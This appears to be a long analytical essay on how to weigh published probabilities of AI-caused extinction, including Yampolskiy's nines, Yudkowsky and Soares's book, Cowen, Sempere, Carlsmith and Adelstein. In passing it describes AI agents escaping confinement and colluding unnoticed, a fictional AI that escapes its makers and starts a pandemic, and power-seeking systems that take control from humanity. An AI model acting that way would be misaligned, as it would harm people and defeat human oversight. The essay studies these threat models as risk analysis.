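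The third step is to treat every bug as fatal. Fridman objected that it is "a big leap" from making a system do something unintended to making it kill billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with the system's capabilities, so a failure that is harmless today would not be harmless in a superintelligence. In 2026 he cited a recent incident in which a large group of AI agents broke out of confinement and worked together for months before anyone noticed. The incident is good evidence that control can fail, but people eventually discovered it and survived, so it can't settle whether they would recover from a worse failure.

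Koçak and colleagues find that one of the main disagreements between Yampolskiy and LeCun is about recovery. They agree that extinction is unacceptable and about what current AI can do. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies. For example, each person's AI assistant would block manipulation by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. If he is right, people could usually fix a failure of control.

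As for the fifth step, Yampolskiy himself wrote in 2020 that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk." It means the superintelligence makes the decisions. He has also described futures in which people live like animals in a zoo, or suffer so badly that they wish they were dead. Many people would count both as catastrophes, but neither is extinction, which is what most reports of his estimate refer to.

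### Objections to the impossibility argument

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk criticized a similar use of Rice's theorem in a paper by other scholars. They gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Its behavior is entirely predictable, even though no method can predict the behavior of every program. Engineers choose which programs to write, and they have formally verified some large ones, including an operating system.

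Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They also argue that developers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Nobody has shown that a system built this way could be superintelligent, and a proof is useful only if it defines "aligned" well. But their result contradicts the idea that Rice's theorem makes provable alignment impossible.

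Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made the same objection. He wrote that developers would have almost no chance of controlling a machine that arrived from outer space, but that they are designing this machine themselves. Yampolskiy concedes this in theory but replies that, in practice, the first general AI will probably come from people who aren't thinking about safety. He observes that a leading AI conference drew about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, which suggests a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers get there first. If those researchers are ten times as productive as the others, the chance rises to about 9%. He concludes that there is a 91% probability of having to deal with an "arbitrary" AI.

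That is a rough guess from 2020, and leading companies now employ alignment researchers, such as Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't fit his headline figures. Rice's theorem would be relevant in 91% of cases, and to reach 99.9% overall, catastrophe would have to be at least 98.9% likely in the other 9%, where developers had designed the system for safety from the start. He would need other arguments to support that number. He offers some, for example that formal verification never reaches full certainty and that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside the part people have checked. These are reasons to doubt a guarantee of safety, but they don't show that a carefully designed system would fail 98.9% of the time.

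In an older objection, which Yampolskiy quotes in full, Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes between proving something impossible from stated axioms and calling it impossible because "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is after the first kind of impossibility, but everything in his argument after the theorem is closer to the second. His comparison with perpetual motion obscures this difference. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, which they have tested in many experiments, but there is no equally well-tested law that an intelligent system must eventually turn against the people who made it.

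Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that control is possible, and he said on The Great Simplification that he had not really heard a counterargument. It is reasonable to ask developers to prove that a dangerous technology is safe before they build it, but that rule doesn't yield a probability of catastrophe. An inspector may close a bridge because nobody has proved that it will stand, without being 99.9% sure that it will fall.

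### How much doubt the nines allow

The ceiling on high estimates limits how much doubt Yampolskiy can have about these judgments. If ε is the chance of error and q is the fallback probability, then ε(1 − q) can be at most 0.1% for an estimate of 99.9%, and at most 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, for an estimate of 99.999999%. The table gives the largest ε that each estimate allows at three values of q.

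| Estimate | If q is 10% | If q is 50% | If q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 90 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.999999% | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million |

Someone who thinks that AI would be very dangerous even if Yampolskiy's argument failed can defend 99%, and perhaps 99.9% if they are also very sure of the argument. They can't defend the figure in the last row. Turing's proof may deserve that much confidence, since it is short and generations of mathematicians have checked it, but no judgment about how companies will design AI or how a superintelligence would treat people deserves nearly as much. The figure has the same problem as the collider bound of two in a billion, although it is close to 100% rather than zero. In the collider case, the chance of a mistake in the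 calculation was small, but still far larger than the risk that the calculation gave.

Yampolskiy's own work gives a reason to doubt an estimate this high. He holds that we can never be certain that complex software is free of errors, and his 2020 paper extends this to mathematical proofs, in which we can have only "probabilistic confidence." A long argument that combines theorems, analogies and forecasts must be at least as vulnerable to error. When the host of Digital Disruption asked him why he didn't say 100%, he replied, "I could be wrong," and said that one of his proofs might not be solid.

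Yampolskiy's unconditional estimate must also allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. He campaigns for a permanent ban, and in September 2026 he named several encouraging signs: the US government had banned a few models, leaders of top laboratories had said they might be open to a pause, and about 1,200 employees had asked for government help in slowing down. If there is even a 1% chance that such efforts succeed permanently, and narrower AI tools pose little risk of extinction, his unconditional estimate can't be much above 99%.

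### A danger that returns every year

Yampolskiy's best reply is that safety has to last forever, while a catastrophe has to happen only once. He told Fridman that defenders can "keep up for a while" but not indefinitely, because attackers need to find only one weakness. As long as the risk never goes away, yearly risks that aren't extreme can compound into an extreme total. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the total risk is 99.4%. A yearly risk of 6.7% gives 99.9% over the century, and one of about 17% gives 99.999999%.

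But the calculation assumes that the yearly risk continues. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it ends after ten years, because governments enforce a lasting ban or researchers find a method of control that keeps working. The risk over those ten years is about 40.1%, and the total for the century becomes

0.8 × 99.4% + 0.2 × 40.1% ≈ 87.6%.

Lengthening the period adds little to the total. Even with no time limit, the first term rises only to 80% and the total to about 88%, which is the ceiling for an ε of 20% and a q of 40.1%. However long the period, someone who starts from a 5% yearly risk can reach 99.9% only if they put the chance that the danger ends after ten years at no more than one in 600. To reach 99.999999%, they must put it at no more than one in 60 million.

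Doubt about the size of the risk has a similar effect. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. Compounded over a century, those rates give 99.4% and 9.5%, which average about 54%. Averaging the yearly rates first and compounding the resulting 2.55% gives 92%, but that is a mistake because the same rate, whichever it is, applies every year. Each year of survival would also be evidence for the lower rate.

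The long-run risk therefore depends on the chance that the yearly risk falls to near zero and stays there. Yampolskiy thinks it can't, because AI will keep improving and the gap between it and its human overseers will keep widening. He also doesn't think a safe AI could supervise the next one, since the supervisor would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controlled, and somebody would first have to control the supervisor. These arguments are serious, but they are judgments about the whole future of AI research and government, and compounding the yearly risk doesn't make them more certain.

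### Forecast or emphasis

Yampolskiy has explained his nines in two ways. On Digital Disruption he said that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his, and that each time "another nine has to be added logically." An extra nine cuts the chance of survival to a tenth, so this is correct only if each new reason would by itself make catastrophe 90% likely in the cases where all the earlier reasons had failed. The reasons aren't independent in that sense, because most of them would fail together if, for example, nobody ever built superintelligence.

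Yampolskiy later explained the number quite differently. When Hagens asked in September 2026 whether he had changed his 99%, he said that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence." He added that a person asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine would simply say zero, and that his own number was likewise "a general statement" in which the individual nines don't correspond to anything. The show notes for The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods* call the 99% an impossibility claim "rather than a calibrated forecast," which is the podcast's wording but matches what he said. In 2024, TweakTown had guessed that he mainly wanted to raise concern about AI development.

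Taken this way, the figure is his model's own estimate and leaves out the possibility, which he admits elsewhere, that the impossibility argument is wrong. Correcting for that possibility therefore doesn't count any doubt twice. With ε and q both at 10%, 99.999999% becomes 91.0%, compared with 90.9% for someone who starts at 99.9%. The five extra nines raise the corrected estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

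## Does ignorance point to disaster or to safety?

Yampolskiy begins with theorems about what nobody can verify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begin with a more ordinary observation, that AI developers have little control over the goals their systems end up with. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they take this as a reason to expect disaster. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as important as AI, and he concludes from this that extinction is a remote possibility. Ignorance alone can't support both conclusions, so each side must also be relying on something else.

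### A predictable end without a predictable path

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They mean this literally. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares called building such a system soon "a death sentence" and complained that people mishear him as warning about a tiny risk.

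AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) starts the book's argument with how companies make AI models. A new model is billions of random numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would make the right output more likely, and adjusts it slightly. After an enormous number of adjustments the model is useful, but its makers can't read its goals from the weights, much as geneticists can't read a person's character from their DNA.

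Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain why those goals may be strange. Natural selection favored ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a liking for sweetness. Their descendants still like sweetness, and have invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. An AI trained to please people might likewise end up wanting something that only coincided with pleasing people during training, and pursue it in unexpected ways once it had the power. People would die as a side effect, because keeping them alive is rarely the best way to achieve something else.

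Yudkowsky and Soares argue that not knowing what a superintelligence will want is no reason to expect safety. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book, they imagine an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody could calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. The prediction works because almost all the arrangements the molecules could take are liquid, and physicists have good grounds for treating the possible arrangements as about equally likely. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares can't say which goal a superintelligence will end up with, but they believe nearly all the possible goals end with people dead.

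They call a prediction like this an "easy call." They think it is a hard call how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but an easy call that it would. Similarly, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves.

### Which doubts lower the estimate

Much of the uncertainty about superintelligence doesn't affect this conclusion. The AI might have any of a huge number of strange goals, and it might win with a plague or with a technology nobody has thought of. These uncertainties are inside the model, like uncertainty about where one molecule will go. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. They offer the story as an illustration, and their conclusion could hold even if every detail of it were wrong. Quirk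 worries that readers who quibble with the plot will think they have refuted the argument.

Doubt about the model itself does lower the estimate. The ice melts because its molecules have many possible liquid arrangements, each about as likely as any other. Nobody has a comparable reason to treat an AI's possible goals as equally likely, and developers are trying hard to make some goals more likely than others. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Without specific evidence, nobody should suspect a plot, even if most possible goals behind sharing cookies aren't generous and a few involve poison.

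The example is a little too favorable to AI, because people know a lot about coworkers from experience and nobody has met a superintelligence. Still, we can't judge the risk from the number of bad goals without knowing how likely each one is. Suppose only one kind of goal in a million is safe for people. If training picks goals at random, the chance of survival is one in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that training steers goals well enough to give people a 50% chance of survival, the overall chance is about 5%, or 50,000 times as high. A thousand times as many bad goals would hardly change the 5%.

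Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer, but they give a reason to think that training steers an AI's values. Natural selection can adjust only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, so they consider it closer to upbringing than to evolution. Upbringing often shapes values, as when people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest come to condemn it too.

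Soares doesn't think the good behavior of today's AI proves much. One would expect a chatbot to be helpful if training instills the right goals, but also if it instills odd goals that happen to overlap with the right ones. If helpful behavior is equally likely in both cases, seeing it should change nobody's mind. Even if it were 95% likely with the right goals and only 70% likely with odd ones, someone who started out 90% sure of odd goals should still be about 87% sure.

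Soares thinks the failures are more informative, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can explain why they shouldn't. Barnett and colleagues reply that the failures on the book's list, which include flattery, cheating and antisemitism, are human faults and so suggest human drives rather than alien ones. A superintelligence with human faults could also be very dangerous, but that would be a different danger, and we couldn't get its probability from the argument about a vast space of alien goals.

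The model also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would win. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap AI models could monitor the outputs and messages of stronger ones, and laboratories could make it harder to steal weights or start a pandemic. By the time a superintelligence appears, there may also be billions of capable AI agents that could help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents might cooperate and leave people out, since nobody would know how to steer them either. This answer relies on their argument about goals, so a mistake in that argument would also weaken their case that a superintelligence would win.

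Kraus also raises the possibility that, before anyone builds a superintelligence, AI systems might help researchers solve alignment or smaller disasters might push governments to act. The book's claim is conditional on systems being built with roughly today's understanding. Progress of this kind would mean that condition no longer held, but it wouldn't refute the book.

Yudkowsky once gave an estimate without that condition. According to Kraus, he told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. The remaining 0.5% has to cover both the chance of a successful ban and every possible flaw in the argument. If the fallback probability q is 50%, the chance of model error ε can be at most 1%, and if q is 10%, it can be at most about 0.56%. Kraus calls such confidence premature, but also warns that "uncertainty cuts both ways," so skeptics should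 not declare victory.

### Their answer to the charge of pessimism

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are pessimists by temperament. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, biotechnology and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war. If that is true, a general bias toward pessimism is less likely to explain their AI forecast, since it should also affect their other forecasts. Their AI forecast could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to mood, such as a poor analogy between training and evolution.

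Yudkowsky and Soares also answer readers who hear plausible stories from both sides and settle on a medium probability. Suppose someone predicts that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Writers could invent hundreds of stories in which that happens and hundreds in which it doesn't, but it would be silly to give the prediction a medium probability. The outcome is too specific to happen unless something powerful is aiming for it. They think a future that is good for people is similarly specific.

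This is a good answer to anyone who merely counts stories, but not to someone who doubts the model. Eight purple whales are improbable on every account of whales that anybody believes. Someone who distrusts the argument about specific outcomes can therefore still be nearly certain that the whale prediction is false, because the fallback probability is as extreme as the original estimate. But human survival isn't improbable on every account of AI. If Barnett and colleagues are right about training, developers are aiming for a future with people in it and have some ability to reach it.

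Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the phrase "easy call" and listed a dozen examples. One of these predictions would have been wrong. Anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose airliner broke up in midair in 1972, to die, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares include her case to offer some hope. The predictions that came true are about matters such as chess programs not throwing away their queens, and none is about what a superintelligence would want. Quirk finds the book less persuasive on that question. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would decide to.

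Yudkowsky and Soares recommend an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and this policy doesn't depend on near-certainty of catastrophe. They note in the supplement that even a fifty-fifty guess would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Quirk thinks the policy should be the same whether the probability of catastrophe is 10%, 50% or 90%. Rejecting an estimate of 99.5% is therefore not enough reason to reject the halt.

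### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, writes that when people began using printing and fossil fuels, nobody could foresee what they would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism," the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely and that extinction by AI is one distant possibility among many.

Cowen also suspects that the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become, whatever the real danger is. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so people who imagine the future from scratch can describe a disaster much more easily than they can describe how a whole society would adapt and hold together.

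He expects AI to cause great upheavals, both good and bad, and has funded some work on alignment, so he isn't complacent about AI in general. His advice to "take the plunge" also depends on claims that have little to do with the probability of extinction. He believes the unusual stability of recent decades will end with or without AI, and that a pause would let China take the lead. Someone could accept those claims and put the risk at 10%, or reject them and put it at 1%.

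Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He defines the fallacy as arguing that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. This is a harsh summary of Cowen's position, since he predicts upheaval, but it fits his step from "unpredictable" to "distant." Alexander couldn't tell what the strongest version of the argument was, so he tried three.

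Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume a low risk until someone gives strong evidence to the contrary. Alexander asks what people should think if astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. No base rate exists for that or for building something smarter than people. One can invent a base rate by choosing what to compare AI with, but the choice determines the answer. Alexander suggests that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture. He also suggests that about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent one, which wiped out its predecessor every time. Laplace's rule of succession gives a risk of about 1% based on the inventions and about 93% based on the species. The history of the species is debatable, but Cowen would still have to explain why the inventions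 are the better comparison.

Alexander's second guess is that Cowen counts possibilities. If a hundred different things could happen and extinction is only one of them, its probability might seem to be 1%. By that method, the estimated danger from the starship would fall each time someone thought of another reason for its visit. The method works only if the possibilities are equally likely, which nobody has shown. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same difficulty when they argue that most directions are bad. They treat a good outcome as one narrow possibility among many bad ones, while Cowen treats extinction as one among many survivable ones. The future can be divided up either way, but neither division shows how likely the outcomes are.

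The last version is about the burden of proof. In the episode announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that the worriers need to make a more convincing case, and a Stanford blog post, *Tyler Cowen*, quotes him as saying he has never been convinced that AI will "rise up and destroy the world." Alexander compares him to doctors early in the Covid pandemic who saw no evidence that the virus could spread between people and told the public to relax. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

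The formula for model error is (1 − ε)p + εq. Someone who is completely agnostic about the pessimists' argument has an ε close to 100%, so the first term nearly disappears and the estimate is almost equal to q. Radical doubt about the argument therefore produces a low probability only if the fallback, q, is low, and Cowen describes q just as "distant."

An agnostic also has to be very confident to reach a low estimate. Suppose the pessimists' model gives a 95% chance of catastrophe and the fallback probability is only 0.1%. To get the total below 1%, the agnostic must be more than 99% sure that the pessimists' model is unsound, which is a strong opinion for someone who believes nobody can predict the future. If the agnostic is only 90% sure, the total is still about 9.6%.

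### What failed predictions of doom are worth

Cowen's conclusion makes more sense as a claim about the fallback probability. Many catastrophes that people predicted in detail, often with good arguments, haven't happened. Someone who knows nothing about AI except that clever people expect it to end the world might reasonably start with a low probability.

Biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* is the usual example of a failed forecast of disaster. Ehrlich predicted mass famine, but within a generation the world economy was flourishing and fewer people were dying of hunger (Optimist Daily, 2012). In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) lists other fears that people once had reason to take seriously, including peak oil and "grey goo," the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume everything on Earth. A forecaster who had given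 each of these a 90% chance would have done very badly.

If 20 serious and comparable warnings have all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 4.5% chance of coming true, which is low but not tiny. It would take about 10,000 failures to bring that chance down to 0.01%. A person could dismiss most warnings of doom at once, but only because they have little support. A warning that many researchers in the field endorse belongs in a smaller group with a shorter record.

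The record is also less reassuring for extinction than for famine. If Ehrlich had been right, billions of survivors would have known it, but nobody would have been left to record that a prediction of extinction had come true. As in the collider debate, researchers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence.

Some warnings did not come true because people acted on them. Quirk's review ends by suggesting that those who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the dangers and wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die." If that is the explanation, the record supports a low q only for a world in which people take the warning seriously, and it gives much less support to Cowen's advice to go ahead.

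Optimistic forecasts have done badly too. Luu checked the records of well-known futurists and found that those who applied one big idea to every subject generally predicted poorly, even when the idea was correct. These ideas included both environmental doomsday and economic growth that would soon make everyone almost infinitely rich. This is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky and Soares, who draw sweeping conclusions from the power of intelligence, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who draws them from the benefits of growth.

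### Long chains of imperfect concepts

A forecaster can seriously doubt the case for doom without putting the risk near zero. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explains why he distrusts estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. His own estimate is about 10%.

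Sempere's main doubt is about long chains of reasoning whose concepts don't quite fit the world. His example is a tax on the value of land. Since nobody can make more land, economists have argued that taxing it would not distort anyone's decisions. The argument looks sound, but officials would have to measure the land's value separately from what its owner had built there, and measuring it could introduce the distortion. Sempere thinks arguments about AI have similar gaps. Many of them began with imagined systems quite unlike the ones companies now build, and he can't tell which of the old worries still apply.

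He also objects to reasoning from the extreme case. He accepts that an AI of unlimited intelligence would obviously be dangerous, but it doesn't follow that the systems of the next few decades will be dangerous in the same way, because the danger could first appear in weaker forms that people have time to handle. His doubt is about timing as well as danger. Sempere gives a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI will be possible and affordable by 2070. If catastrophe depends on such systems, his overall estimate of 10% implies a 25% risk once they are feasible.

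Sempere thinks the available arguments about AI catastrophe are a biased sample, because a small, intelligent community has spent years looking for reasons to worry and no community has spent as long looking for reasons not to. In a discussion he quotes, a colleague compares this to Christian apologetics. People who find the claims absurd seldom spend years refuting them, so newcomers to the debate find believers who are much better prepared than their critics. The believers can also answer each newcomer's objection separately, even if all the objections together would outweigh their case.

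These are reasons to give ε a substantial value. Suppose someone starts at 80% and, after reading Sempere, decides there is a 30% chance that the model behind that figure is unsound. With a q of 10%, the estimate falls to 59%. It can't fall below 56% even if catastrophe is impossible when the model is unsound. With a q of 2%, this correction alone would lower 80% to Sempere's 10% only if ε were about 90%.

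A biased sample of arguments doesn't show that AI is safe either. The missing objections might be excellent, or they might be missing because nobody could find good ones. Sempere seems to recognize this, since he still considers extinction from AI an important risk. He suggests that his group split its forecasts into two questions: whether a model is roughly correct, and how likely catastrophe is if it isn't. The answer to the second question is q, which his post doesn't estimate.

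He says that unknown unknowns should pull very high probabilities toward 50%, but his own examples could pull them well below that. He expects surprises such as a pandemic or a nuclear war mostly to delay advanced AI, and a long enough delay would push the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 toward zero.

### Doubting only the other side's model

A commenter in a forum discussion of Cowen's post pointed out that radical uncertainty about AI would require optimists to become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. The commenter admitted that they would have to worry more. Hardly anyone in the public debate uses uncertainty this way.

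People usually find reasons to doubt the other side's thinking. Cowen says pessimists are afraid because destruction is easy to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares compare confident AI developers to alchemists, who made things up instead of admitting that they didn't know. Either explanation may be right, and if so, the rival's model is more likely to be wrong. But each side then falls back on what it already believed. Cowen assumes that an unpredictable future will probably include people, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it probably won't.

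Suppose a pessimist's model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, a skeptic's gives 1%, and each admits a 20% chance that their model is wrong. The effect on their estimates depends almost entirely on how they choose q, the probability of catastrophe if their model is wrong.

| | Model's own estimate | Corrected, with q from their own side | Corrected, with q from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 99% | 98.2% (q = 95%) | 79.4% (q = 1%) |
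| Skeptic | 1% | 1.2% (q = 2%) | 20.6% (q = 99%) |

If each side takes q from its own view, both can admit considerable doubt and barely change their minds. Taking q from the other side's view usually goes too far, because one model can be wrong without its best-known rival being right.

It helps to write down all the possibilities at once. Imagine someone who gives a 20% chance that the pessimist's model is sound, a 50% chance that the skeptic's is, and a 30% chance that neither is, in which case they put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Their overall estimate is

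0.2 × 99% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 23.3%.

The remaining possibilities give an average risk of about 4.4% if the pessimist's model is wrong and 45.6% if the skeptic's is wrong. The same person therefore needs a low fallback probability when correcting the pessimist and a much higher one when correcting the skeptic, and either correction leads back to 23.3%. The weights are invented, but any consistent set of beliefs has this structure. Pessimists who use a q of 95% must believe that almost every alternative to their own model gives nearly as high a risk. Skeptics who use 2% must think the pessimist's model has almost no chance of being right, even if their own is wrong.

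### What would justify a fallback probability

Some people treat 50% as the neutral choice. Alexander writes that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as that "bloxors" are "greeblic," should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone with a different number has to make a specific case for it. The rule is reasonable for nonsense words, since we have no reason to favor the statement over its denial.

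Using 50% to represent ignorance fails when there are more than two possibilities. AI might kill everyone, leave people alive without control of their future, or leave them in charge. Giving each outcome 50% produces a total of 150%, while dividing 100% evenly gives extinction 33%. Dates raise the same problem. Someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance by 2050 and also a 50% chance by 2100 implies that the second half of the century adds no risk. A q of 50% is therefore a definite claim that, if the model failed, a catastrophe of the specified kind would be as likely as not by the specified date, and it needs evidence like any other claim.

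Garfinkel, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that different starting points explain much of the disagreement about AI. Some very worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, which treats the probability as high until evidence lowers it. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low probability and want an argument for raising it. When evidence is scarce, people end up near where they began, and he thinks it is very unclear how to choose the starting point.

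Part of the answer is to ask how a particular model would fail. For example, the claim that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone might be wrong because training gives AI systems decent goals, in which case the main remaining danger might be people who misuse them. Or it might be wrong because people could contain a system with bad goals, though they might still fail. If someone gives the first explanation a 70% chance and thinks it leaves a 3% risk, and gives the second a 30% chance and thinks it leaves a 10% risk, their q is 5.1%. Other people will use different numbers, but they can argue about each one, which is hard to do with a bare 50% or "distant."

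These figures should depend as little as possible on the model that has supposedly failed. If we doubt Cowen's model because AI may be an exception to the rule that technologies turn out well, he can't use that rule to support a low q. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares can't support a high q by repeating that most possible goals are deadly if the doubt is about whether the goals training produces are typical of the possible ones.

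Garfinkel also explains how someone can expect to become less worried and still be right to worry now. He imagines hearing about a possible threat to human survival and giving it about a 10% chance. He would then expect, with about 90% probability, that understanding the threat better would reduce his concern. If his estimate would fall to 1% in those nine cases out of ten, it would have to rise to 91% in the remaining case for his present 10% to be consistent, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%. Researchers can use tested models and historical data to clarify the risk from climate change somewhat, but they mostly can't do this for AI, so the initial worry remains.

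## Estimates built by multiplying steps

Some forecasters calculate the probability of catastrophe from a series of steps. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Critics can then check the calculation and dispute individual steps, which a bare probability doesn't allow. But every step with a probability below 100% makes the product smaller. At 80% per step, five steps give 33%, ten give 11% and twenty give about 1%. A longer list therefore makes disaster look less likely if the steps are conditions for disaster, and more likely if they are conditions for survival.

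### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this type is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how having power over people would help them. He estimates the probability that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

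| Premise | Probability, given the ones before | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
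| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and calls it highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Raising the first five by at most 11 percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would have been enough to roughly double the product.

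He describes his estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity or deploy one by accident, and less capable systems might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. His estimate implies about a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, so this addition implies a risk of only 1% or 2% if that happens. If that risk were 5%, the total would be almost 10%, even with the same probability for every premise. He also leaves out disasters in which people deliberately use AI to do harm.

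Carlsmith knew that the format could bias him. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. He therefore reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This supports his original estimate only weakly, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also points out that a forecaster who uses fewer premises, or estimates the conclusion directly, may not notice how many separate things have to happen.

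His 5% already includes some doubt about the whole argument. He felt that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both when choosing the probabilities. Lowering his 5% for the same reasons would count those doubts twice.

### Five ways to avoid disaster

Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, disputed Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. He argued that five things must go wrong before that happens. Even if each has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is only 59%, and at 80% each it is about 33%. To reach 95% overall, the five would have to average about 99%.

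His own estimate is much lower. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that ordinary training prevents catastrophic misalignment. If it doesn't, he gives a 70% chance that better methods will. If those fail too, he thinks there is a 60% chance that near misses would lead people to shut the systems down, and finally a 20% chance that AI would be unable to defeat humanity anyway. The chance that none of these saves us is

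0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

This number contradicts the book less than it seems to, because the book's claim is conditional on someone building a superintelligence with roughly today's methods. Three of Adelstein's escapes are ways that condition might not be met: nobody builds one, researchers find better methods, or people stop in time. The chance that the other two both fail is 0.3 × 0.8, or about 24%, which is the fairer number to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

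In a published reply, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, accuses Adelstein of the "multiple stage fallacy." Yudkowsky coined the term about ten years earlier for three mistakes. Forecasters don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough after supposing that the earlier ones happened, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also favor middling probabilities, which can make almost anything look unlikely if there are enough stages.

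Adelstein anticipated the charge that he had committed this fallacy. He wrote that people also fail to multiply when they should, and that he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier escapes had failed. He contrasted his chain with Nate Silver's argument about Donald Trump, where a candidate who got through the first few stages would very probably get through the rest.

Harms replies that stating this assumption doesn't guarantee that the numbers reflect it. Adelstein's two alignment stages show why it is hard to tell whether they do. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working and, if it fails, gives better methods a 70% chance too. The second estimate may be right, since the methods would be different. But the failure of ordinary training would also be evidence that alignment is hard, which should lower confidence in the alternatives.

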